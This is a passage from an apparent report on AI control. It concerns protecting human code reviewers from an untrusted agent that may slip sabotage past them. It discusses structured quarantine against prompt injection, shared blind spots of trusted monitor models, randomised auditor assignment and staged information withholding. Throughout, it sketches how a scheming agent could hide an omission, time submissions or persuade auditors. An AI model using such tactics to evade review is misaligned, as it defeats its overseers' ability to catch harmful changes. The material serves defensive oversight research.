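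This is very safe, but it fails when the privileged model has to make a decision that depends on the text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the quarantined model send back only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, none of which can carry a sentence. For a bug report, the quarantined model chooses the kind of bug from a fixed list, estimates how large the repair is, and gives the file and line numbers of suspicious code. The file numbers refer to a list made beforehand, so a file name can't carry a message either.

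Jacob and colleagues tested three agents, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded against the protected versions. The shopping and calendar agents worked as well as before, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate on 180 real bugs fell by about a third, from 68.3% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute this drop to the importance of the written descriptions. Bug fixing is the closest of these tasks to code review, so a developer should expect a substantial drop in performance there too.

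A similar form for reviewing code might look like this, with the entries that a competent trusted model would give for the logging program:

| Question | Allowed values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of change is this? | One of 12 kinds | Rewrite of an existing program |
| How many types of action did the old program record? | Whole number | 30 |
| How many does the new program record? | Whole number | 29 |
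| Which types are missing? | Up to five items from the company's own list | Permission changes |
| Does the agent's note admit every omission? | Yes, no or unclear | No |
| How many submitted tests pass when rerun? | Whole number | 40 |
| Which lines should a person read first? | Up to five ranges, each a file number and two line numbers | File 3, lines 212–240 |

The auditor learns about the missing type in seconds, and the form contains no flattery or pressure to hurry. She can open the lines listed on it and check for herself.

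### What the form cannot say

The form has no place for an innocent explanation of the gap, such as that another program now records permission changes, or for a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by letting the agent ask any question about the hidden text, as long as it specified the type of answer in advance. On ten specially built websites, agents did their tasks as well as they did with full access, at up to 1.84 times the cost. On the code-hosting site GitLab, they could not answer questions that needed an answer in words, such as what new feature a user was requesting. They could do these tasks when the quarantined model was allowed to return text that the user had approved. In code review, a person who has no say over the change could read and approve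 the trusted model's written comment before the auditor sees it.

In *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, a quarantined model may answer a question only with one of three fixed values, "yes", "no" or "unclear". This limits the untrusted text's influence to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information per question, provided that the timing of the answer reveals nothing. The paper notes that the answer can still be wrong.

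This limitation matters more for auditors than for software agents. An attacker who wants an agent to do something unrelated to its task has to get an instruction through, and a yes or no can't contain one. An untrusted model that wants a bad change approved only has to influence a choice between accepting and rejecting, and a single yes or no can do that. If the auditor approves whenever the form says that nothing is missing, one false entry gets the change approved.

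A developer can make false entries less likely by keeping the trusted model away from the agent's arguments. The question about missing types concerns only the code, so the copy of the trusted model that answers it doesn't need to see the note. Nikolić and colleagues similarly send each piece of untrusted text to a fresh copy of the quarantined model, so that one misleading passage can't affect the rest. Better still, an ordinary program could fill in some of the entries, so that nobody would have to trust a model's count. It could perform one action of each of the thirty types and count how many appear in each log.

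### Auditors may come to depend on the intermediary

Participants in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5 on average, though few had much experience with anything like it. That trust is useful when the adviser is right, but an auditor who has worked with a good adviser for months may stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged.

What the intermediary shows the auditor seems to make a large difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker and tested ten ways of using it to help people judge sentences written by an AI. The checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences it was least sure of, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority view of several people working without it was right 71.3% of the time. People relied on the checker too much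 when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence on these sentences. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found helped them where the checker was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people judged these sentences with that evidence and the checker judged the rest.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with showing people an AI's answers. On questions where the AI was unsure, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was a statistically insignificant 5.3 points, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

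These findings favour using the trusted model to direct the auditor to parts of the code rather than to recommend a decision. In the form above, the line numbers and the name of the missing type are safer than an overall verdict, because she has to look at the code to use them. Even this help may not last. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Auditors are experienced from the start, so a developer should keep measuring whether the trusted model still improves their decisions.

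### Models tend to make the same mistakes

A second trusted model is most useful if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose each model misses 20% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad changes get past both, but if the second model misses half of what the first one missed, 10% do.

Different AI models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different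 companies.

Models' errors are correlated in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for grading.

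Adding more trusted models is therefore a weak remedy, particularly if they are copies. Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges and instructed some of the judges to hold false beliefs. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they mixed different models, but slightly lowered it when all the judges were the same model. Agreement between similar models is also poor evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) detects shared errors by looking for contradictions in the models' answers, but there are none to find when the models are all wrong in a consistent way.

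Sabotage differs from an honest mistake because the untrusted model may know that the new program omits permission changes. A trusted model trained on similar data won't necessarily miss the omission, but the untrusted model can probably predict what the trusted model tends to overlook and hide the sabotage there.

The developer has the most reason to trust its own older models, since it knows how it trained them, but these are also the models most likely to share the untrusted model's blind spots. Another company's model would be somewhat more independent, but using it means trusting that company and perhaps sending it the code. The gain in independence may also be small, since in the collection of 349 models, coming from the same company raised the rate at which models agreed on wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points. The program that counts entries in the two logs shares no training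 data with either model, so where it applies, it is a better second check than any of these models.

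## Rotate auditors and assign cases at random

A trusted model can improve what an auditor reads, but a person still makes the decision. Rotation changes who that person is. It is meant to keep auditors from growing to trust the untrusted model over long contact, and to keep that model from predicting who will decide and saving a bad change for the auditor most likely to accept it.

If auditors swap every Monday and the agent can see the rota, it can wait to submit a change until an auditor it prefers is on duty. To prevent this, the developer has to draw an auditor at random after the agent has submitted its change.

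### A good track record makes an AI more persuasive

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an adviser's past accuracy affects its influence. People answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the person's own answer.

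In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and people learned the right answer after each conversation. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the fifth conversation if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, and 55% if it had done so in only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

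People thought that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made errors about equally rarely, but a perfect record made them rate only the AI as more reliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has so far. Alternatively, the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers too badly to get credit for them.

Another experiment comes closer to sabotage. In the fifth conversation, the AI argued against the correct answer that the person was most sure of. People were 95% confident in these answers on average. The AI still talked 67% of people into the wrong answer when its four earlier pieces of advice had been good, compared with 21% when they had been bad. An agent that does honest work for months before submitting one bad change would be in a similar position to the AI that had given good advice.

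### New auditors are not sceptical ones

Most of the gap between 90% and 55% arose because people lost trust in the AI with the mixed record, so these results support rotation less than they seem to. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the rise from there to 90% was not statistically significant. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. In a fairer comparison, the rise was from 74% to 90%, which was barely significant, but in a third the rise was not significant.

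A new auditor may therefore trust the agent nearly as much as the one she replaces. Rotation could even make things worse, since people who had seen the AI get two answers wrong were harder to persuade (55%) than people who had never dealt with it (74%). A developer that moves an auditor who has caught an agent making mistakes loses what she learned, unless her successor reads a list of those mistakes.

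The list should describe each mistake without guessing at its cause. After the AI had argued for four wrong answers, people rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the experimenters had told the AI to mislead them.

People also have to find out that the advice was bad. Jones and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that people were unsure about. When they got no feedback, the AI persuaded 89% of them after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones. Auditors get some feedback, because bad code often breaks something, but they may never discover successful sabotage, and the agent responsible would then have as clean a record as an honest one.

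Moving an auditor to another agent may not reset her trust either. In some conditions, the AI sent only one line naming an answer, with no conversation. Fewer people followed these hints, but among those who got feedback, 25% followed the last hint after four right ones, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. Some of the trust therefore seems to come from the AI's record rather than from rapport. If all the company's agents run on the same model, an auditor will probably carry her trust in one agent over to the next. The developer might need to have her audit work written by people or by a different model for a while.

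Jones and colleagues studied five short conversations in a single session. A year of daily contact could build much more trust than they found, but it could also give auditors many more chances to catch mistakes.

### How long influence lasts

How long an auditor should stay away from an agent depends on how quickly the agent's influence fades. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after the conversation. In their 2026 study, 2,782 people responded to a follow-up after a median of ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

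Influence seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. One month away from an agent might remove about 60% of the effect of a conversation, and nine more months only roughly another 25%. If influence kept fading at the first month's rate, only about 0.01% of the effect (0.4¹⁰) would be left after ten months.

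Suppose an auditor has one persuasive conversation with an agent each month, the effects add up, and 40% of the accumulated shift in her views survives to the next month. Her total shift would approach 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67 times the effect of one conversation. If rotation meant she dealt with the agent only every ten months, and 14% of the shift survived the gap, the total would approach 1/(1 − 0.14), or 1.16 times the effect of one conversation. Rotation would reduce the peak influence by about 30%, and most of the remaining influence would come from the latest conversation. It is unknown whether effects add up this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

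Rotating auditors does little to limit the influence of the latest conversation, because an auditor may approve a change minutes after reading the agent's note. Rotation is more useful against lasting beliefs, such as the belief that an agent's tests are always thorough.

### What rotation does to bribery

Governments rotate officials mainly to prevent bribery. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this with a game in which students played firms and public officials for 30 rounds. In each round, a firm could offer the official money, and the official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm but cost all the other players money. If an official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3% chance that the official and the firm would lose all their earnings and leave the game.

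When the same firm and official played together throughout, officials made the harmful decision in 43.3% of rounds. When the computer matched firms and officials at random in each round, the rate was 14.3% and the average bribe was 43.7% lower. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated less often with strangers.

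Rotation makes bribery harder because an official who helps a firm can't count on being rewarded in the next round. But an AI's argument doesn't depend on a reward, and it can persuade an auditor the first time she reads it. The closest parallel to bribery is probably an auditor who goes easy on an agent because its clear notes help her finish her cases faster. Rotation might weaken that habit, but it would do much less against a convincing false claim.

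Rotation also may not discourage a model from trying to influence its auditors. In a similar experiment, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) found that rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted, but not the share of firms that offered them.

There is little evidence on rotation from real administrations. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of research on customs services, found that most of the support for rotation comes from economic models and laboratory games. It does describe one success in Moldova, where the customs service reported that after 80% of an office's staff had moved, the office collected more revenue in a week than in the whole previous month. But in Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to the rotation of customs officers. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret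 rotation schedule to criminal groups, and an AI agent that can read the company's calendar could get the auditors' schedule without bribing anyone.

### What auditing adds

Financial regulators also require rotation. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to a rule that the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the company may keep the same audit firm. The European Union also limits how long the audit firm can stay, generally to ten years, though member states can extend this. Evidence on whether such rules improve audits is mixed. A new auditor has weaker ties to the client but knows less about its business, like an auditor new to the logging program.

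In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, so they could choose lenient ones. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

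The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, it changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants also polluted less. Audit firms that worked under the old and new rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

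But rotation doesn't explain the improvement. The old rules already nominally barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The reform added random assignment, which stopped plants from choosing their auditors. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because they introduced it together with the central payment and the repeat measurements.

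They argue that the measures support each other, because random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover a proper audit, and repeat measurements don't help much when auditors can still win business by being lenient. An AI developer could copy all of these measures by drawing auditors at random, giving them enough time to review each change, and having someone else review a random fifth of their decisions from scratch. The extra time would serve the same purpose as the higher fee, since an auditor with ten minutes to review two thousand lines can't check much of them.

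### Who runs the draw

Random assignment is not a safeguard if someone can rig it. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) studied Madagascar's main port, where a computer was supposed to assign import declarations at random among about 16 inspectors. The researchers looked for inspectors who handled a particular customs broker's declarations far more often than chance would explain, and concluded that someone had manipulated the assignment of 10% of all declarations. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and found fraud in them less often. The researchers estimate that the average tax on these declarations would have been 26% higher without the manipulation.

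The customs service then handed the draw to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. After a few months, however, the customs service's own IT staff found a way to keep some declarations out of the draw. The suspicious pairings returned among the 7.2% of declarations they withheld.

The same danger is worse for AI developers, because AI agents write much of their software and could end up maintaining the program that assigns auditors. The random assignment should therefore run on a system that no untrusted model can read or change. Somebody should also check that every merged change went through the random assignment.

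The Madagascar method also works for code review. If an agent submits 600 changes to twelve auditors, random assignment should give each about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. An auditor who has received 80 is more than four standard deviations above the average, which is reason to investigate.

Resubmitting a change must also not give the agent a new draw. Suppose two of the twelve auditors would accept a bad change, and the agent gets a new draw each time it withdraws and resubmits it. In three attempts, it has a 42% chance (1 − (10/12)³) of reaching at least one of them. The developer can prevent these redraws by sending every later version of a change to the auditors who saw the first one.

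### Two swayed auditors out of twelve

Random assignment works best with more than one approver. Suppose two of the twelve auditors will approve anything from a certain agent, while the other ten would reject the bad change it is about to submit. If each auditor has a fixed line of work, the agent can get the change approved by submitting it in a line that belongs to one of those two. If the developer instead draws one auditor at random, the change still passes with probability 2/12, or 16.7%.

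If two randomly drawn auditors must both approve, the change passes with probability (2/12) × (1/11), or 1.5%. If three are drawn and the majority decides, the change passes when the three include both swayed auditors. Ten of the 220 ways to choose three auditors from twelve include both, so the probability is 4.5%.

| Who decides | Two of twelve swayed | Four of twelve swayed |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, whom the agent can choose | 100% | 100% |
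| One auditor, drawn at random | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A majority of three, drawn at random | 4.5% | 23.6% |
| Two auditors, drawn at random, who must both approve | 1.5% | 9.1% |

Extra approvers help most while few auditors are swayed. When the number of swayed auditors rises from two to four, the risk doubles with one approver, but it grows about fivefold when a majority of three must approve and sixfold when two approvers must both agree. A developer that relies on a second approver therefore needs to notice early if auditors are becoming too easy to convince.

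Requiring a second approval for every change also halves the number of changes the twelve auditors can review in a day, from 576 to 288. And if each auditor independently rejects 10% of good changes by mistake, requiring two approvals raises the share of good changes rejected to 19%.

A majority of three auditors lowers that share to 2.8%. It needn't take much more auditing time than two approvals, because the third auditor only reads a change when the first two disagree. With the same error rate, they disagree on 18% of good changes, and the team could review about 264 of them a day. A developer might use the majority rule for ordinary features, where the main concern is rejecting good work, but should probably require both approvals for changes to monitoring software.

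### More auditors exposed to the model

When cases are assigned at random, all twelve auditors read a given agent's notes, rather than the single auditor who would read them under fixed assignment. An agent that would have swayed one person therefore has a chance to sway all twelve.

Suppose this lighter contact sways each auditor with probability *q*. The chance that a randomly drawn auditor is swayed is also *q*, no matter how many auditors there are. Drawing a single approver at random therefore helps only if lighter contact sways fewer people than heavy contact would have, or if the agent would otherwise have chosen its auditor. If two auditors must approve and the agent sways each independently, the chance that both are swayed falls to *q*², which is 2.8% when *q* is one in six.

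That independence is doubtful, because both auditors read the same note. Suppose a note has a one in six chance of convincing every auditor and otherwise convinces none. The bad change then passes with probability 16.7%, whether one auditor has to approve it or all twelve do.

People probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In the 2026 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. It would therefore be hard to pick auditors whose background protects them. However, of the people who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI and the rest did not.

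The simplest way to make the two approvals more independent is to give the auditors different things to read. One can read the agent's note, while the other sees only the code and the test results. The note can then convince only one of them, although a misleading choice of tests could still fool both.

### Rotation loses expertise

An auditor who has worked on the logging program for a year knows which types of action it should record, but her replacement may have to learn this from the agent's note. Abbink notes that his game left out such losses of knowledge and the cost of training people for new jobs. U4's review lists both among the main drawbacks of rotation in customs.

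Auditors who lose expertise may also lose protection against persuasion. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they found that people who started with the right answer were harder to mislead if they were confident in it. The AI's estimated success rate was 82% with people who were 50% confident and 60% with people who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who started with the wrong answer (83% and 77%). If the confident people were right because they knew the subject, then knowledge protects people mainly against false arguments, which is the protection an auditor needs. A developer that rotates its auditors too often would lose some of that protection.

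A reasonable compromise is to keep a specialist on each line of work and draw only the second approver at random. This is less safe than drawing both at random. If two of the twelve auditors are swayed and the agent knows that a certain specialist is one of them, a bad change in that specialist's line of work passes when the other swayed auditor is drawn, with a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. With four swayed auditors, the probability is 3/11, or 27.3%. These probabilities are six and three times as high, respectively, as with two random approvers.

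For the logging program, the compromise still seems worthwhile as long as the developer has no particular reason to doubt the specialist. The sabotage consists of one missing type of action, and two randomly chosen auditors who don't know the program could easily both overlook it. For routine changes that any of the twelve can understand, drawing both approvers at random is better.

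## Withhold information that biases auditors or identifies them

A second approver adds little if she knows that the specialist has already approved the change, because she may just agree with him. The developer can hide the specialist's verdict from her, along with which model did the work, that model's track record and its stated confidence. The developer can also hide from the model who its auditors are, what they have approved before and what they care about.

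Forensic science provides decent evidence that the wrong information biases experts. The evidence that an AI gains much from knowing its listener is weaker, but nobody has tested an AI that has worked with the same person for a year.

### How forensic examiners unmask a case in stages

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. They were wrong. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, list four things that could have biased them:

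- A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar.
- The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone.
- They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list.
- The colleagues who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already declared one.

An auditor at an AI developer can easily be in the same position when she reads the agent's verdict alongside the code, knows the agent's reputation, and sees that a colleague has approved.

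Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA laboratories. Samples from crime scenes are often degraded or contain DNA from several people, so an analyst has to judge which genetic variants are really there. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see it in an ambiguous sample. Under their procedure, the analyst works in this order:

1. Interpret the sample from the scene, including how many people contributed to it and which variants the test may have missed.
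2. Write down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. Receive the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim, and work out what the remaining contributor's profile looks like.
4. Calculate how common such a profile is in the population.
5. Receive the suspect's profile and compare it with what is already on paper.

A case manager who knows the whole case decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information away from the analyst.

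The 2008 procedure did not limit how much analysts could later revise their first reading. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) considered this too lenient even if analysts documented every change, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested that analysts also record how confident they are in the first reading. A change to a tentative reading is then easy to justify. If an analyst wants to reverse a confident reading, the laboratory can have another examiner do a blind review, or forbid the change.

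Laboratories also need a way to decide which information to withhold. Quigley-McBride and colleagues ask laboratories to rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how much its meaning depends on the reader, and how irrelevant it is to the task. They suggest rating another examiner's verdict at 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so a verifier should not see it.

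### How strong the evidence of bias is

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17% of their judgements after the experimenters suggested that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. But examiners are not fully consistent anyway, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time. The suggestions may therefore explain less than half of the 17%.

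Early critics thought supporters of the procedure overstated the evidence of bias. In a commentary on the 2008 proposal, Brent Ostrum pointed out that several of the supporting studies had tested only students, and that two studies of qualified fingerprint examiners had five and six participants. In those two, context mostly pushed examiners away from declaring a match. Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped.

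Ostrum's objection has weakened. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Wells's objection is harder to answer, because evidence that context biases people doesn't measure how many errors sequential unmasking prevents.

Scores from a machine can bias people too, which matters for auditors who see a trusted model's ratings. Stewart and Kukucka had 149 laypeople compare a photo of a criminal with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned "confidence score". People rated the face with a score of 98 at 4.21 out of 7 for similarity, and the face with a score of 84 at 3.20. However, the scores did not affect which candidate they identified. In an earlier study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search. Experts spent longer on whichever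 print was at the top of the list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that experts are as susceptible to bias as novices, because experience strengthens their expectations, and that trying hard to be unbiased can backfire. If he is right, a developer can't solve the problem by warning its auditors about bias.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

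*Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with AI advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's advice together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnosis.

When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its advice at once reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. After seeing the AI's advice, those who had judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI.

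Judging first seemed to make people ignore good advice as well as bad. For the findings on which experts usually agree, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong, though these differences are small enough to be chance. If they are real, judging first raises average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. A developer worried about sabotage might still accept that trade with an AI that is nearly always right, since one harmful change could do far more harm than rejecting several improvements.

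People who judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment can still be swayed by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about half of the way to the AI's. The effect was stronger under time pressure, which is a concern for an auditor with forty changes to review. The response format may explain much of the contrast with the radiologists, who had to answer yes or no, whereas an assessment on a scale can move part of the way. An auditor also decides yes or no, but her confidence in that decision could shift as the pathologists' assessments did.

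The order in which people read information matters even when they don't notice its effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four Amazon products. The summaries influenced people more when they read them before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. An auditor may therefore be mistaken when she sincerely says that she relies mostly on the code.

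### One code review in stages

For the logging program, the case manager could be any employee without a vote on the change. He would give the auditor the material in this order:

| Stage | What the auditor receives | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's list of actions the program must record, the code, and logs from the old and new programs | Accept or reject, her reasons and her confidence |
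| 2 | The agent's tests and note | Any change of decision, and the evidence that caused it |
| 3 | Which model wrote the change, and its record | Any further change, and why |
| 4 | The other approver's verdict | Nothing, because her decision is now final |

Suppose the auditor notices at stage 1 that the new program does not record permission changes, and she rejects it with 90% confidence. At stage 2, she reads the agent's claim that another program took over this job last week. She opens that program's log, finds the records and changes her decision, citing the log. The procedure should work this way, because the agent's claim led her to a fact she could check.

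Now suppose the agent writes only that the new program records everything the old one did, and she starts to think she misread the code. If she switches from a confident rejection to approval, she has no new evidence to cite. The reversal then goes to a colleague who receives only the stage 1 material.

The procedure doesn't help her reach a correct first judgement; it only protects one she has already made. If she overlooks the missing type at stage 1, the later stages probably won't reveal it. A trusted model could mark suspicious passages in the code for her. Given the results of the fingerprint study, the case manager should show her these passages in random order and without scores.

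Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first took no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. It would probably slow code review, because an overloaded auditor may currently approve a change after reading little more than the note, whereas a radiologist has to examine the X-ray anyway. The developer should probably save the full procedure for changes to monitoring software and other sensitive systems.

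Hiding the model's record until stage 3 prevents a good record from making the AI more persuasive, but it also prevents a bad record from making auditors rightly suspicious. The case manager can partly make up for this by using the record to decide how many auditors a change needs, without telling them why.

### Whether auditors should know that an AI wrote the text

Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and that it persuades them more as a result. This is a reason to hide from auditors that a note comes from an AI. Other evidence is less clear:

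- *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people received equivalent advice under a "human" or an "AI" label. They changed their beliefs by similar amounts.
- PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise the AI as an AI.
- In debates run by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed that their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. This is only a correlation, and well-made arguments may have led people to suspect an AI.

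Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change an AI's mind. This can only matter when people have a chance to argue, so the explanation fits the advice experiment, which found no difference. It fits the conspiracy result less well, although people may defend a firm belief against anyone.

Disguising the agent as a person would be a poor response even if the effect is real. Auditors who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust the company's other safeguards. Many would also recognise the AI anyway, since people in the debates identified GPT-4 about three times out of four. At a company where AI writes more than 80% of the merged code, an auditor who assumed every change came from an AI would usually be right.

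It would be better to get the auditor arguing again. Before approving a sensitive change, she could have to write down her strongest objection to it and what she did to check that objection. She wouldn't send this to the agent, so it wouldn't matter whether she thinks the agent can change its mind. Nobody seems to have tested this with auditors, but the writing would take a few minutes and wouldn't require deceiving anyone.

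### What an AI gains by knowing its listener

An agent that knows its auditor can open its note with "You were right last week that lost records are the most serious problem we have." The largest study of such personalisation suggests that it adds little. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- They gave the model the listener's starting opinion and the listener's own explanation of it.
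- They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. No personalisation method added more than one point in any study. Wachowiak and colleagues found no reliable benefit, though their human study was too small to rule out a large one.

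Salvi and colleagues seemed to find a much larger effect from personal information. In their experiment, 900 people debated social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. The information did not measurably help human debaters.

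The 81% combines the benefit of personalisation with the benefit of using GPT-4 instead of a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the benefit of personalisation. The original article reported this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with the information, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (*p* = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

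Smaller studies also have mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to a reader's psychological traits. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that highly customised political messages did no better than a single basic argument. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones.

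The donation result supports drawing auditors at random after the agent has submitted its work. A note tailored to one of the twelve auditors would then have an 11 in 12 chance of reaching someone else, who might find it less persuasive than a plain note because it was personalised for the wrong person.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main groups, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants and could detect a difference of less than half a point.

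The length of the messages may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments, and knowing the listener could help it choose. The models in the larger study could make many more claims, and probably raised something the listener cared about without knowing anything about them. If this is right, knowing the auditor would help an agent more when its notes must be short, so a developer that strictly limits their length has more reason to hide the auditor's identity.

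Listeners also reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. An AI that starts with no information about a listener can still respond to each objection, so even the "non-personalised" groups in these experiments received some personalisation. The experiments therefore measure only the value of giving the AI extra facts at the start, which could be small even if adapting to the listener matters a great deal.

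*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that it is more useful to ask which method of personalising works best. A persuader that knows its listener can still send the generic message, so extra information shouldn't hurt a persuader that uses it well. On this view, the weak results may mean only that these models used these facts poorly.

### A year with the same auditor

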